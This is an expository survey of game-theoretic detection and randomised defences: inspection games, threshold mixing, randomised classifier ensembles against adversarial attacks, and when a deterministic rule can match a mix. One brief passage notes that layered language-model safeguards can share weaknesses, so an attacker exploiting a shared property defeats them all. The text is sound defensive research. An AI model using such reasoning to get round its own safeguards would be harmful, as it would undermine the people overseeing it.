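False alarms can produce a mixed equilibrium even when checking is free. Avenhaus shows this with a model of arms control, in which an inspector checks whether a state is keeping to a treaty. The state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. The inspector loses c from an undetected violation and a smaller amount, a, from a detected one, because even a detected violation means the treaty failed to deter the state.

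Let β be the probability that verification misses a violation. With no false alarms, the state prefers to comply whenever β is below b/(b + d), and there is an equilibrium in which the inspector verifies and the state complies.

Now let verification raise a false alarm against a compliant state with probability α, at a cost of e to the inspector and a separate cost to the state. If the state were certain to comply, verification could only produce false alarms, so the inspector would stop. The state would then violate. Provided that verification is accurate enough to make violation unattractive when it takes place, both sides mix, and the probability of a violation, v, satisfies

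1/v = 1 + ((c − a)/e) × ((1 − β)/α)

Suppose that the inspector's gain from catching a violation is ten times the loss from a false alarm, and that verification catches 90% of violations. A false-alarm rate of 5% then gives a violation rate of about 0.55%, and a rate of 10% gives about 1.1%. For a detector this sensitive, the violation rate is nearly proportional to the false-alarm rate.

Avenhaus then considers an inspector who always verifies, chooses how sensitive the test is and credibly announces that choice. The inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that makes violation unprofitable, and the state complies.

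### Mixing detection thresholds

Most detectors have an adjustable sensitivity, which raises the question of whether a defender should randomise that too. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Lemonia Dritsoula, Patrick Loiseau and John Musacchio find that the defender usually should. Their defender observes the behaviour of someone who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user. Normal users behave according to a known distribution. An attacker chooses a behaviour v, gets a reward R(v) whether or not the defender flags it, and pays a cost c_d if flagged. The payoffs are

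Attacker: R(v) − c_d × 1{v is flagged}
Defender: −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (share of normal users flagged)

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users per attacker.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that a defender who may use any rule for flagging behaviour needs only threshold rules, which flag every behaviour worth at least t to an attacker. The payoffs depend only on how likely each behaviour is to be flagged, and in equilibrium that probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises. Randomising over thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that follows this pattern. With 20 possible behaviours, this reduces the number of rules the defender must consider from about a million to 21.

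If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂, and so on, then, except at the ends of the range in use,

probability of threshold rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d
probability of an attack worth rᵢ = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × (share of normal users at rᵢ)

Under the first formula, a more rewarding attack carries just enough extra risk to cancel its extra reward. Under the second, the attacker copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only among the more rewarding behaviours.

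In an invented example, one app in five in an app store is malicious. An app can show adverts at a low, medium or high rate, worth 1, 2 or 3 to a malicious owner. Of the normal apps, 70% use the low rate, 20% the medium and 10% the high. Detection costs a malicious owner 4 and benefits the store by 4, and a false alarm costs the store 2. In equilibrium, the store flags both medium and high rates with probability 25%, only high rates with probability 25%, and nothing with probability 50%. A malicious owner then expects to net 1 from any rate. The high rate, for instance, earns 3 but carries a 50% risk of losing 4. Malicious owners choose the low, medium and high rates 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, so they use the medium rate twice as often as the high rate, as normal apps do.

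For each malicious app, the store loses 1 to the app itself and 0.8 to false alarms, so its payoff is −1.8 whichever rate the owners choose. The best fixed rule, which flags only high rates, guarantees only −2.8, because malicious owners can move to the medium rate.

This guarantee holds for the same reason as the one in the ticket game. The cost of false alarms depends on the defender's rule and on normal users, not on the attacker's actions. Adding this cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum and leaves the defender's payoffs unchanged. Every equilibrium therefore gives the defender the same payoff, although the attacker's payoff can vary between equilibria.

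Dritsoula and colleagues note that the harm to the defender needn't equal the attacker's reward, since a difference that depends only on the attack doesn't affect which rule the defender prefers. This is correct for the equilibrium, but the equilibrium mix may no longer give the defender the best worst-case payoff. If a malicious app at the high rate did harm of 10 instead of 3, the equilibrium would be unchanged, but the store's mix would guarantee only −8.8, whereas always flagging the high rate would guarantee −6.8.

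The model also assumes that the attacker keeps the reward after detection and that the cost of detection is the same for every attack. The paper treats the first assumption as reasonable for fake news and malicious apps, which do their damage before anyone flags them, but not for spam filters, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing.

### Defences that lower ordinary accuracy

Defending an image classifier often causes it to make more errors on unaltered images. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, cite a network whose accuracy on such images fell from 95.2% to 87.3% after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered images by training it on them. They calculate that the undefended network makes fewer errors overall if attackers have altered less than about 17% of the images.

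In their game the defender chooses between an undefended and a defended model, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. The attacker controls only a limited share of the items. An attack is worthwhile if its success rate exceeds a break-even level:

(cost of making the attack + penalty for failure) / (gain from success + penalty for failure)

If the two models cost the same to run, the defended one is more accurate when the share of altered items exceeds

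(accuracy lost on unaltered items) / (accuracy lost on unaltered items + accuracy gained on altered items)

The game has a unique equilibrium in which both sides mix if the attacker gains from attacking the undefended model but not the defended one, and controls a larger share of items than the second formula gives.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that attackers often meet the first condition. Attacks take few resources and usually go unpunished, so the break-even success rate is close to zero and the attacker always attacks. The defender then uses whichever model is more accurate given the share of items that attackers control. If that share is as low as 1%, as they think it may be in practice, the more accurate model could well be the undefended one.

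Accuracy in a mixed equilibrium, where one exists, is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. In an invented example, an undefended model is right on 95% of unaltered items and 5% of altered ones, and a defended model is right on 87% and 45% respectively. The attacker controls 30% of items and breaks even at a 75% success rate. In equilibrium, the defender uses each model half the time, the attacker alters one in six of all items on average, and accuracy is 80%. If the attacker altered all 30%, accuracy would be as follows:

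| Policy | Accuracy when the attacker alters 30% of items |
|---|---|
| Always undefended | 68.0% |
| Equal mix | 71.2% |
| Always defended | 74.4% |

Both models are less accurate on altered items, so the worst case for any policy is an attacker who alters as many items as possible. Against that attack, a mix's accuracy lies between those of the two models. Randomising therefore can't raise worst-case accuracy above that of the better model in this game, even when it is the only equilibrium behaviour. Mixing helps in the worst case only when the attacker has different methods that exploit different weaknesses, and this attacker has only one method.

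Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, derive similar conditions for a different attack. Vehicles jointly train a detector of false safety messages, and an attacker corrupts some of the training data. Let the attack succeed with probability r_A without the defence and r_D with it, and let attacking and defending cost c_A and c_D. If c_A lies between r_D and r_A, and c_D is less than r_A − r_D, then

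probability of attack = c_D/(r_A − r_D)
probability of defence = (r_A − c_A)/(r_A − r_D)

A higher cost of attacking, c_A, has the same effect as a higher penalty in the inspection game: the defender defends less, and the attack rate does not change. But the attacker incurs c_A whether or not the defender defends, so attacks stop altogether once c_A exceeds r_A. In the inspection game, no penalty is large enough to stop attacks altogether, because the attacker risks the penalty only when the defender checks.

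### Randomising to meet a cap on false alarms

Statisticians found a use for randomised detectors that doesn't involve an attacker. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked which test catches the most manipulated items while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a cap. According to their lemma, the best test computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed evidence if the item is manipulated divided by its probability if the item is genuine. The test flags the item if the ratio is above a cutoff and passes it if the ratio is below. If the ratio equals the cutoff, the test may need to flag the item at random, with a probability chosen to bring the false-alarm rate up to the cap.

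Suppose that a detector gives only three scores, with these invented frequencies.

| Score | Genuine items | Manipulated items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| High | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Flagging only high scores catches 50% of manipulated items with 5% false alarms. Flagging medium scores as well catches 80% with 20% false alarms. If false alarms are capped at 10%, the best fixed rule is to flag only high scores, which produces half the false alarms allowed. If the defender also flags medium scores one time in three, false alarms rise to 10% and detections to 60%.

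Drawing between two thresholds gives the same result. The defender uses the strict threshold with probability two thirds and the loose one with probability one third:

false alarms: ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%
detections: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 80% = 60%

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each threshold's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. Choosing at random between two thresholds can achieve any point on the straight line between them. This helps if the curve has gaps, as it does here, or dips below that line. If the curve is smooth and bows upwards, it lies above the line, so a single intermediate threshold does better than randomising.

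This gain comes from averaging over items whose scores have fixed frequencies, so it would remain even if everyone knew which threshold was in force, as long as nobody adjusted to it. The cap holds only on average. The detector runs at a 20% false-alarm rate for a third of items, which may be unacceptable if the cap is meant to hold for each individual.

### When the attacker can tamper with both kinds of item

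In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Benedetta Tondi, Neri Merhav and Mauro Barni add an attacker to the Neyman–Pearson problem. Each item is a sequence of n symbols from one of two random sources, one for genuine items and one for the alternative. The attacker may distort either kind, up to a limit on the average distortion per symbol. The defender sees the resulting sequence and bases the decision only on how often each symbol occurs. The defender must keep the false-alarm rate below e^(−nλ), for a fixed λ > 0, even under the worst tampering with genuine items. Subject to that cap, the defender minimises the miss rate and the attacker maximises it.

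As n grows, the attacker has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the defender does, unlike in matching pennies, where each player's best move depends on the other's. The attacker sorts the permitted alterations into classes by how many symbols of each kind they change into each other kind, picks a class at random, and then picks a random alteration within it. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector or the two sources.

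A random choice can be optimal here because the number of classes grows only as a power of n, while error probabilities shrink exponentially. For sequences of two symbols, an attack designed for a particular detector can produce at most (n + 1)² times as many misses as the random attack. That factor doesn't affect the exponential rate at which misses decline, which is the measure of success in the game. It could matter a great deal for short sequences, since it is about 10,000 at n = 100.

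The defender also has a dominant strategy in the limit, which follows from the cap. For each sequence received, the defender considers every sequence that the attacker could have started from, and raises the alarm only if even the one most like the genuine source's output is too unlikely to have come from that source. The defender has to be this lenient because the attacker might tamper with genuine items, so whether the attacker actually does so makes no difference to the miss rate. When the measure of distortion is a metric, as ordinary distance is, being able to alter both kinds of item helps the attacker exactly as much as being able to alter only non-genuine items with a distortion limit equal to the sum of the two limits.

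Tondi and colleagues allow the defender to randomise, and they write the optimal rule as a probability of raising the alarm. But in the version of the game where the attacker does not alter genuine items, a deterministic rule does equally well in the limit.

In the Bayesian version of the game, which has no cap, the attacker has the same dominant strategy, but the defender no longer has one. The defender's best rule is a reply to the attack a rational opponent would choose.

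## When does a mix beat every detector it is made from?

A mix beats all of its members when enough items have separate weaknesses, meaning that the attacker can fool each detector on the item but needs a different manipulation for each. The number of items needed depends on how unequal the detectors are. This assumes that the attacker works item by item, gets one attempt at each and, as before, doesn't see which detector is drawn. The comparison is with the best single detector in the mix, not with a new detector the defender might build from the members.

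### The matching penny gap

Suppose that darkening a photograph fools detector A, brightening it fools detector B, and no permitted change fools both. An attacker can then make either detector alone get this photograph wrong, but an equal mix still gets it right half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this a matching penny configuration, since the attacker succeeds only when the change matches the detector that was randomly chosen.

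They measure the defender's advantage with a quantity called the matching penny gap. For an item x and a mix that uses detector hᵢ with probability qᵢ, let

V(x) = total probability of the detectors that the attacker can fool on x, using a different manipulation for each if necessary
S(x) = largest total probability of detectors that a single manipulation of x can fool
Gap(x) = V(x) − S(x)

With equal probabilities, the photograph has V = 1 and S = ½, so its gap is ½. If the defender used A 70% of the time, the attacker would attack A, S would be 0.7, and the gap would fall to 0.3. If only A were vulnerable, V and S would both equal A's probability, and the gap would be zero.

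The gap gives an exact formula for the mix's risk. A detector used alone gets an item wrong whenever some permitted manipulation fools it, so its adversarial risk is the share of items on which it is vulnerable. Averaging these risks with the mix's probabilities gives

Σᵢ qᵢ Risk(hᵢ) = E[V(x)]

Against the mix, the attacker has to settle on one manipulation before the draw. The best choice is the one that fools the largest total probability of detectors, so

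Risk(q) = E[S(x)]

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the identity:

Risk(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ Risk(hᵢ) − E[Gap(x)]

The gap is never negative, so a mix is never worse than the average of its members. A deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores, however, can do worse than its worst member, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

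Beating the average isn't enough, though, because the defender could simply use the best member. By the identity, the mix beats the best member if and only if

E[Gap(x)] > Σᵢ qᵢ Risk(hᵢ) − (risk of the best member)

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points on a plane, where the attacker can move any point by a distance of up to 1 and each detector separates the labels with a straight line. One point carries half of all items and has one label. The other three (left, right and bottom) each carry a sixth and have the other label. The lowest risk a straight line can achieve is ⅓, and two lines achieve it. One is vulnerable at the left and bottom points, and the other at the right and bottom points. The attacker has to move the bottom point in a different direction to fool each line.

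An equal mix of the two lines has a risk of ¼. The whole improvement comes from the bottom point, where the gap is ½ on a sixth of the items:

⅓ − ½ × ⅙ = ¼

The lines also differ at the left and right points, but this doesn't help. One line is vulnerable at the left point and the other at the right, so the mix gets each point wrong half the time. Together these errors equal what either line would have suffered alone. Against an item-by-item attacker, mixing therefore helps only if the detectors fail on the same items for different reasons, not if they fail on different items.

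### Two detectors

For two detectors, Dbouk and Shanbhag reduce the condition to a comparison of two numbers. Let r_A and r_B be the detectors' risks, and let s be the share of items on which both are vulnerable but no manipulation fools both. Mixing beats both detectors if and only if

s > |r_A − r_B|

When this holds, the best mix uses each detector half the time, and its risk is (r_A + r_B − s)/2. Otherwise, the defender does best by always using the better detector.

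To prove this, sort the items into five groups. If the defender uses A with probability q, the attacker causes these errors:

| Which detectors the attacker can fool | Share of items | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Either, but not with the same manipulation | s | the larger of q and 1 − q |
| Both with the same manipulation | c | 1 |
| Only A | a | q |
| Only B | b | 1 − q |
| Neither | the rest | 0 |

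The mix's risk is therefore

Risk(q) = s × max(q, 1 − q) + c + aq + b(1 − q)

Since r_A = s + c + a and r_B = s + c + b, a − b equals r_A − r_B. As q rises, the risk changes at the rate (r_A − r_B) − s from q = 0 to ½, and at the rate (r_A − r_B) + s from ½ to 1. If s is larger than |r_A − r_B|, the risk falls until q = ½ and then rises, so the minimum is at q = ½. If s is smaller, the risk either rises or falls over the whole range, so the minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1.

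Take detectors with risks of 0.4 and 0.5, so that s must exceed 0.1. If 30% of items have separate weaknesses, the equal mix has a risk of

(0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.30

This is ten percentage points better than the stronger detector. If only 5% of items have separate weaknesses, the equal mix has a risk of 0.425, which is worse than the stronger detector's 0.4, and no other mix of the two has a risk below 0.4.

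A defender with two detectors has only three policies to compare: always using A, always using B, and choosing between them with a fair coin. An uneven mix, such as 60:40 in favour of the stronger detector, is never the best one. This is because each detector is either vulnerable on an item or not. On an item where the two have separate weaknesses, the attacker only needs to know which detector is more likely to be used, and that changes only when the probability of using A crosses one half. In the earlier example, where the attacker chose a method, the best mix used A with probability 0.375 because each detector's accuracy against a method could be any percentage.

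*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* gives a similar condition for people who adapt to a classifier that judges them. Randomising can help if the best fixed classifiers make some errors and two of them are equally good, but no single response is best against both. When two classifiers have equal risk, the right-hand side of Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition is zero, so any positive share of separate weaknesses is enough.

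### Larger menus

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, with three detectors, one of ten policies is always optimal: any single detector, an equal mix of any two, an equal mix of all three, or a mix that uses any one detector half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

An invented example shows when an uneven mix is best. On half of the items, one manipulation fools detector A and another fools both B and C. On the other half, A is safe and the attacker can fool B or C but not both. Always using A gives a risk of 50%, and so does an equal mix of all three. Using A half the time and B and C a quarter each gives 37.5%. This mix gives B and C together the same weight as A because a single manipulation fools them both on the first half of the items.

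The number of candidates grows quickly with more detectors, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a limit on what any mix can achieve. Number the M detectors from the lowest risk, r₁, to the highest, r_M. Then for every mix

Risk(q) ≥ the smallest of r₁/1, r₂/2, r₃/3, …, r_M/M

For example, if the risks are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, the four ratios are 0.30, 0.20, 0.167 and 0.225, so no mix can have a risk below 0.167.

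To see why, let n be the number of detectors that the defender uses with probability above t, where t is between 0 and 1. On any item where at least one of these n detectors is vulnerable, the attacker can cause an error with probability above t. The share of such items is at least the highest risk among the n detectors, which is at least rₙ and so at least n times the bound. Over all t between 0 and 1, the average share of items with an error probability above t is the mix's risk, and the average n is the sum of the detectors' probabilities, which is 1. So the mix's risk is at least the bound.

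Reaching the bound requires that no manipulation fools more than one detector on any item, and that the weaknesses are nested, so that wherever a stronger detector is vulnerable, every weaker detector in the mix is too. If both conditions held in the example, the defender would use each of the three best detectors a third of the time. At least one of the three is vulnerable on 50% of items, and on those items the attacker can fool only one of them, so the risk is ⅓ × 50% = 16.7%. Adding the fourth detector and using all four equally would raise the risk to 22.5%.

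Nesting follows from the identity, even though it sounds like the opposite of diversity. If the weaker detectors were safe on some item where the strongest was vulnerable, they would have to be vulnerable on other items instead, because their total risks are fixed, and the attacker would have more items to attack.

The bound also suggests Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule of thumb for adding a detector, which is that detector m + 1 should have at most (1 + 1/m) times the risk of detector m. The second detector may therefore have up to twice the risk of the first, but the fifth may have only a quarter more than the fourth. The rule is a strict requirement only for the second detector.

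### Two extreme cases

A mix can have zero risk even when an attacker can always fool each of its detectors individually. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the attacker can move a single item from the centre of a circle to anywhere inside or on the circle. Each detector's decision boundary is a straight line that touches the circle at one point, and the detector mislabels anything on or beyond that line. The attacker can fool any one detector by moving the item to that point, so each has a risk of 1. But each line touches the circle at a different point, so no move fools two detectors. An equal mix of M such detectors therefore has a risk of 1/M, which is exactly the bound. If the defender draws from the lines in all directions with equal probability, the risk is zero.

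The perfect mix's zero risk depends on the attacker's exact reach. If the attacker can move the item 10% further than the circle's edge, a single move crosses the lines for about 14% of directions, and the risk rises to 14%.

At the other extreme are detectors with parallel decision boundaries. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, each detector gives one label to everything within a certain distance of a shared region, and that distance differs between detectors. If an item belongs outside, any move that brings it inside the smallest boundary also brings it inside the larger ones. If it belongs inside, any move that takes it past the largest boundary also takes it past the smaller ones. So whenever two detectors are vulnerable on the same item, a single manipulation fools both. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, which makes the mix's risk the plain average of its members'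 risks, and the best member does at least as well as any mix.

The same reasoning applies to a detector that compares a single score with a randomly chosen threshold. Randomising the threshold helped in the app-store example because malicious owners had to give up income to get under a stricter threshold, but an attacker limited only by distance loses nothing by evading the strictest threshold every time.

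The gap depends on both the items and the detectors, since a weakness matters only where items are within reach of it. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study this for classifiers with more than two labels in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. For data made up of separate points, they recast the problem of minimising risk as set packing, the problem of choosing sets that don't overlap.

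### Why the gain is usually small

Neural networks tend to be closer to the parallel case than to the circle, because a manipulation that fools one network often fools another, which researchers call transferability. Every item on which a manipulation transfers moves from the group with separate weaknesses to the group with shared ones. The members' own risks stay the same, but s falls, and the risk of the equal mix rises by half the amount that s falls. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that transferability makes it very difficult in practice for s to be large compared with the two risks.

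*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews one explanation. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the item increases the network's loss fastest. If two networks' gradients point the same way, their losses behave similarly around the item, and more of the manipulations that work on one probably work on the other.

A mix may also fail to help because one detector is much stronger than the other. An item counts towards s only if both detectors are vulnerable on it, so s can't exceed the stronger detector's risk. Suppose a strong detector has a risk of 0.2 and a weak one 0.6. A mix helps only if s is above 0.4, but s can be at most 0.2, so no amount of diversity can make this mix worthwhile. With risks of 0.2 and 0.3, a mix can help, but only if the detectors have separate weaknesses on more than half of the items where the strong one is vulnerable.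 In general, that fraction has to exceed (r_B − r_A)/r_A, where A is the stronger detector.

The method in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* runs into this problem. Its second classifier is the best reply to attacks on the first and does well against those attacks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag note that it has a risk of 1 against an attacker who targets it directly. Their bound then implies that the mix can be right more than half the time only if the first classifier already is. The 2020 paper reported 55% accuracy under attack for its mix, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. If the first classifier was about as robust as the adversarially trained one, the mix's true worst-case accuracy was at most 50%, and the attack in the test was too weak to reveal this. The paper also found a best mix of 90:10, which the two-detector theorem rules out as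 a unique optimum.

None of this refutes the paper's theorem, which concerns an attacker who is penalised for altering items. Without the penalty, the attacker can attack the weak classifier wherever that does more damage.

Adding enough weak detectors can help, but only if their weaknesses are separate. If the first detector has a risk of 0.3 and all the others have a risk of 1, the bound is the smaller of 0.3 and 1/M. The defender therefore needs at least four detectors in total to improve on the first, and with four, the mix can do so only if almost no manipulation fools two of them at once.

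### Measuring the gap and training for it

A defender with two detectors can estimate s from three ordinary tests: attack A, attack B, and attack the equal mix. Rearranging the formula for the mix's risk gives

s = r_A + r_B − 2 × (risk of the equal mix)

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, one small image classifier was right on 42.0% of attacked images alone, and a mix of it with a second was right on 44.4%. If the two were about equally robust, they had separate weaknesses on only about 5% of images, out of a possible 58%, meaning that each could be fooled but no single attack fooled both.

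The accuracy of this estimate depends on the strength of the attack on the mix. Finding one manipulation that fools both detectors is harder than fooling either alone. If a weak attack misses such a manipulation, a shared weakness will look like two separate ones, and randomisation will look better than it is.

Common measures of diversity don't solve this problem, because they compare detectors' errors on a given set of inputs, whereas the gap depends on every manipulation the attacker could use. For example, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if diverse models fail independently under an attack aimed at the single best model, the chance that a majority vote fails shrinks exponentially as models are added. Independence is plausible when the attacker targets one model, but an attacker who knows all of them can search for a manipulation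 that makes them fail together.

According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), researchers have combined safeguards for language models without measuring whether the safeguards make different errors. The paper also notes that an attacker who targets a property shared by all the safeguards can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

Training methods mostly target the gap indirectly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reviews methods that train networks so that their gradients point in different directions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect such methods to increase the gap, but they leave a formal link, and training that optimises the gap itself, to future work. Gradients that differ at the original item don't rule out a shared manipulation further away, and the attacker needs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag train each new classifier on attacks against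 the whole mix, including the new classifier itself. This discourages shared weaknesses while keeping the new classifier strong enough to be useful.

Another approach is to give the detectors different evidence. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train each member on a different subset of an item's features and draw several members at random for each query. Whether this creates separate weaknesses depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose detectors A and B share no features. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can make the changes that fool A and B at the same time, so the gap is zero however different the detectors are. If the limit is on total distance, making both changes uses more of it than making one. When fooling either detector takes a move of 0.8, fooling both takes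 √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13, so an attacker who can move the item by 1 can fool either detector but not both.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues assume an attacker who minimises total distance, but they judge their defence by the number of queries an attacker needs to find a successful manipulation. The random answers could raise that number by slowing the search, even if the gap were zero.

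## Can one deterministic detector do as well as a mix?

With two labels, one deterministic detector can always match a mix's worst-case accuracy if the attacker alters each item separately, alterations within a fixed limit carry no penalty, and the defender can build a new detector from the ones in the mix. If any of these conditions fails, a mix can have better worst-case accuracy.

In the earlier example, a mix of A and B guaranteed 65%. Suppose the defender now acquires detector D, which is right 70% of the time against either method. As with detector C, the defender then does best to use D alone, and the value of the game rises to 70%. Mixing now gains nothing, although A, B and the attacker haven't changed, because the gain from mixing depends on which detectors are available. A defender who has only A and B should therefore ask whether some fixed combination of them would do as well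 as D.

### Turning a mix into a fixed rule

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simple way to build such a combination. Let p(x) be the probability that the mix flags item x as manipulated:

p(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{hᵢ flags x}

The defender computes p(x) and flags the item whenever p(x) is above a fixed cutoff α, instead of drawing a detector from the mix. For any mix of finitely many detectors, at least one cutoff provably gives a rule whose adversarial risk is no higher than the mix's.

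The proof treats genuine and manipulated items separately. Suppose that x is genuine. The attacker's best move against the mix is to the place within reach where p is highest. If p is 0.7 there, the mix raises a false alarm 70% of the time. A fixed rule raises a false alarm exactly when its cutoff is below 0.7, which is true of 70% of the cutoffs between 0 and 1. With a manipulated item, the attacker instead looks for the place where p is lowest. If p is 0.2 there, the mix misses the item 80% of the time, and so do 80% of the cutoffs. On every item, then, the mix's chance of an error equals the share of cutoffs at which the fixed rule errs. Averaging over all items gives

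Risk(mix) = ∫₀¹ Risk(rule with cutoff α) dα

The right-hand side is an average over cutoffs, and the best cutoff is at least as good as the average.

This works because the same move is worst for every cutoff. An attacker who wants a false alarm does best by making p as high as possible, whatever the cutoff. The rules behave like the detectors with parallel boundaries in the previous section, which share the same weaknesses, so randomising among them gains nothing. Drawing a cutoff uniformly between 0 and 1 flags each item with probability p(x), just as the original mix does.

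If the mix uses M detectors equally, there are only M rules to compare: flag an item if at least one detector flags it, if at least two do, and so on up to all M. With unequal probabilities, there are at most 2ᴹ rules. Each rule is a weighted vote. A majority vote uses only one of the possible cutoffs, and the theorem does not imply that it matches the mix. The theorem also does not identify the best cutoff, so the defender has to attack each rule and compare the results.

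### Two worked examples

Meunier and colleagues use a small example to motivate mixing. Items lie on a line, and the attacker can move each one by up to 1. In detection terms, half of the items are genuine and sit at 0, and the rest are manipulated, with a quarter of all items at −1 and a quarter at 1. One detector flags everything left of −½, and the other flags everything right of ½. Each has a risk of 1 when used alone. An equal mix has a risk of ¾, because the attacker can move all manipulated items to 0, where neither detector flags them, but can only move each genuine item to −1 or 1, where one of the two detectors flags it.

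The following calculation checks the theorem and is not taken from either paper. The mix flags an item with probability ½ if it lies beyond ½ on either side, and never flags it otherwise. That leaves two threshold rules.

| Policy | Errors on genuine items | Errors on manipulated items | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does (cutoff below ½) | all | all | 1 |
| Flag only if both do (cutoff ½ or above) | none | all | ½ |
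| Equal mix | half | all | ¾ |

The two rules' risks average ¾, as the theorem requires. No item can be both below −½ and above ½, so the second rule never flags anything. A detector that calls every item genuine therefore beats the mix. No other rule, randomised or not, can do better here, because the attacker can move every item to 0, where a detector can't tell manipulated items from genuine ones. Mixing looked useful only in comparison with the two detectors in the mix.

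The best cutoff can produce a detector with lower risk than the mix. In the four-point example from the previous section, the best straight line had a risk of ⅓ and an equal mix of two lines had a risk of ¼. One threshold rule gives an item the heaviest point's label only if both lines do. The attacker can't fool either line at the heaviest point, so the rule is always right there. At the left and right points, one of the two lines is right under every attack, which is enough to prevent an error. At the bottom point, the attacker can fool either line but not both at once. The rule therefore never errs, and its risk is zero. The other threshold rule, which needs only one line to assign that label, errs on all three lighter points and has a risk of ½. The two rules' risks average ¼, which is the mix's risk.

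### Which attackers the theorem covers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter items of both classes. In many detection games the attacker controls only the manipulated items, but the theorem still holds because the proof handles each class separately. If a genuine item x can't be altered, the mix flags it with a fixed probability p(x), and the same share of cutoffs flags it too. The proof also works when the attacker can alter some items more than others, and when a miss is penalised more heavily than a false alarm.

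The theorem doesn't guarantee that a single cutoff can match the mix when false alarms are capped. It compares weighted totals of the two errors, so the best cutoff may have fewer misses than the mix but more false alarms. In the earlier example with three scores, neither fixed threshold could match the random draw between them under a 10% cap.

The theorem also fails if each alteration reduces the attacker's payoff. In a hypothetical example, detectors A and B are both right on all unaltered items, half of which are genuine. The attacker can move any item to a single spot where A flags everything and B flags nothing. The attacker gains 1 from each error and loses 0.2 for each item moved.

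Against an equal mix, a moved item produces an error half the time, so the attacker nets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per item. A deterministic rule must give the spot one label, so the attacker can move only items of the other class and succeed every time. This nets 0.8 on half of the items, or 0.4 on average. A rule that mislabels either class before any alteration gives the attacker at least 0.5. The mix therefore holds the attacker to a lower payoff than any deterministic rule does, not just A and B.

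If there were no penalty for moving items, the mix and the best fixed rule would both concede 0.5. The mix gains from the penalty because the attacker incurs it even for moves that turn out to be useless against the detector drawn. The result in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* assumes such a penalty, so it doesn't contradict the thresholding theorem.

### Using the item as the coin

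Thresholding can also fail against an attacker who chooses the method. Suppose half of the items are genuine, and A and B are right on all unaltered items. Method 1 alters the manipulated items and Method 2 alters the genuine ones, in both cases so that A flags the altered items but B doesn't.

| Policy | Accuracy under method 1 | Accuracy under method 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 100% | 50% | 50% |
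| Flag only if both do | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Equal mix | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each cutoff is weak against a different method. An attacker who chooses a method for each item could use method 1 on the manipulated items and method 2 on the genuine ones, which would also reduce the mix's accuracy to 50%.

A deterministic rule can still match the mix here, but it needs more information than the two detectors' verdicts. *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) considers a statistician who must choose one of finitely many decisions after seeing an observation. The observation comes from one of finitely many known distributions, but the statistician doesn't know which. If the distributions are atomless, every randomised rule can be replaced by a deterministic rule with the same expected loss under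 each distribution. Atomless means that any set of observations with positive probability can be split into smaller sets that also have positive probability, so no single observation has positive probability.

In a detection game, each method produces one distribution of genuine items and one of manipulated items, so k methods produce at most 2k distributions. The deterministic rule can match the mix's false-alarm and miss rates under all of them, so unlike a threshold rule, it also stays within a cap on false alarms.

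The same authors give the proof in a companion paper, *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (1951). It relies on a theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov, which implies that for finitely many atomless distributions and any fraction c, some set of items has exactly the fraction c of the probability under all the distributions at once. Applied to a mix of detectors, the construction has three steps:

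1. Divide the items into regions in which the mix's probability of flagging is constant. For a mix of A and B, these are the combinations of the two verdicts.
2. Within each region, use Lyapunov's theorem to find a subset whose share of the region equals that probability, whichever method the attacker is using.
3. Flag every item in the subset and pass the rest of the region.

A property of the item can thus replace the coin flip. In the example, the defender could compute a checksum, a number derived from all the digits in an item's file. When A and B disagree, the rule would follow A if the checksum is even and B if it is odd. If even and odd checksums are equally common under both methods, the rule is right 75% of the time under either, and it always gives the same item the same label.

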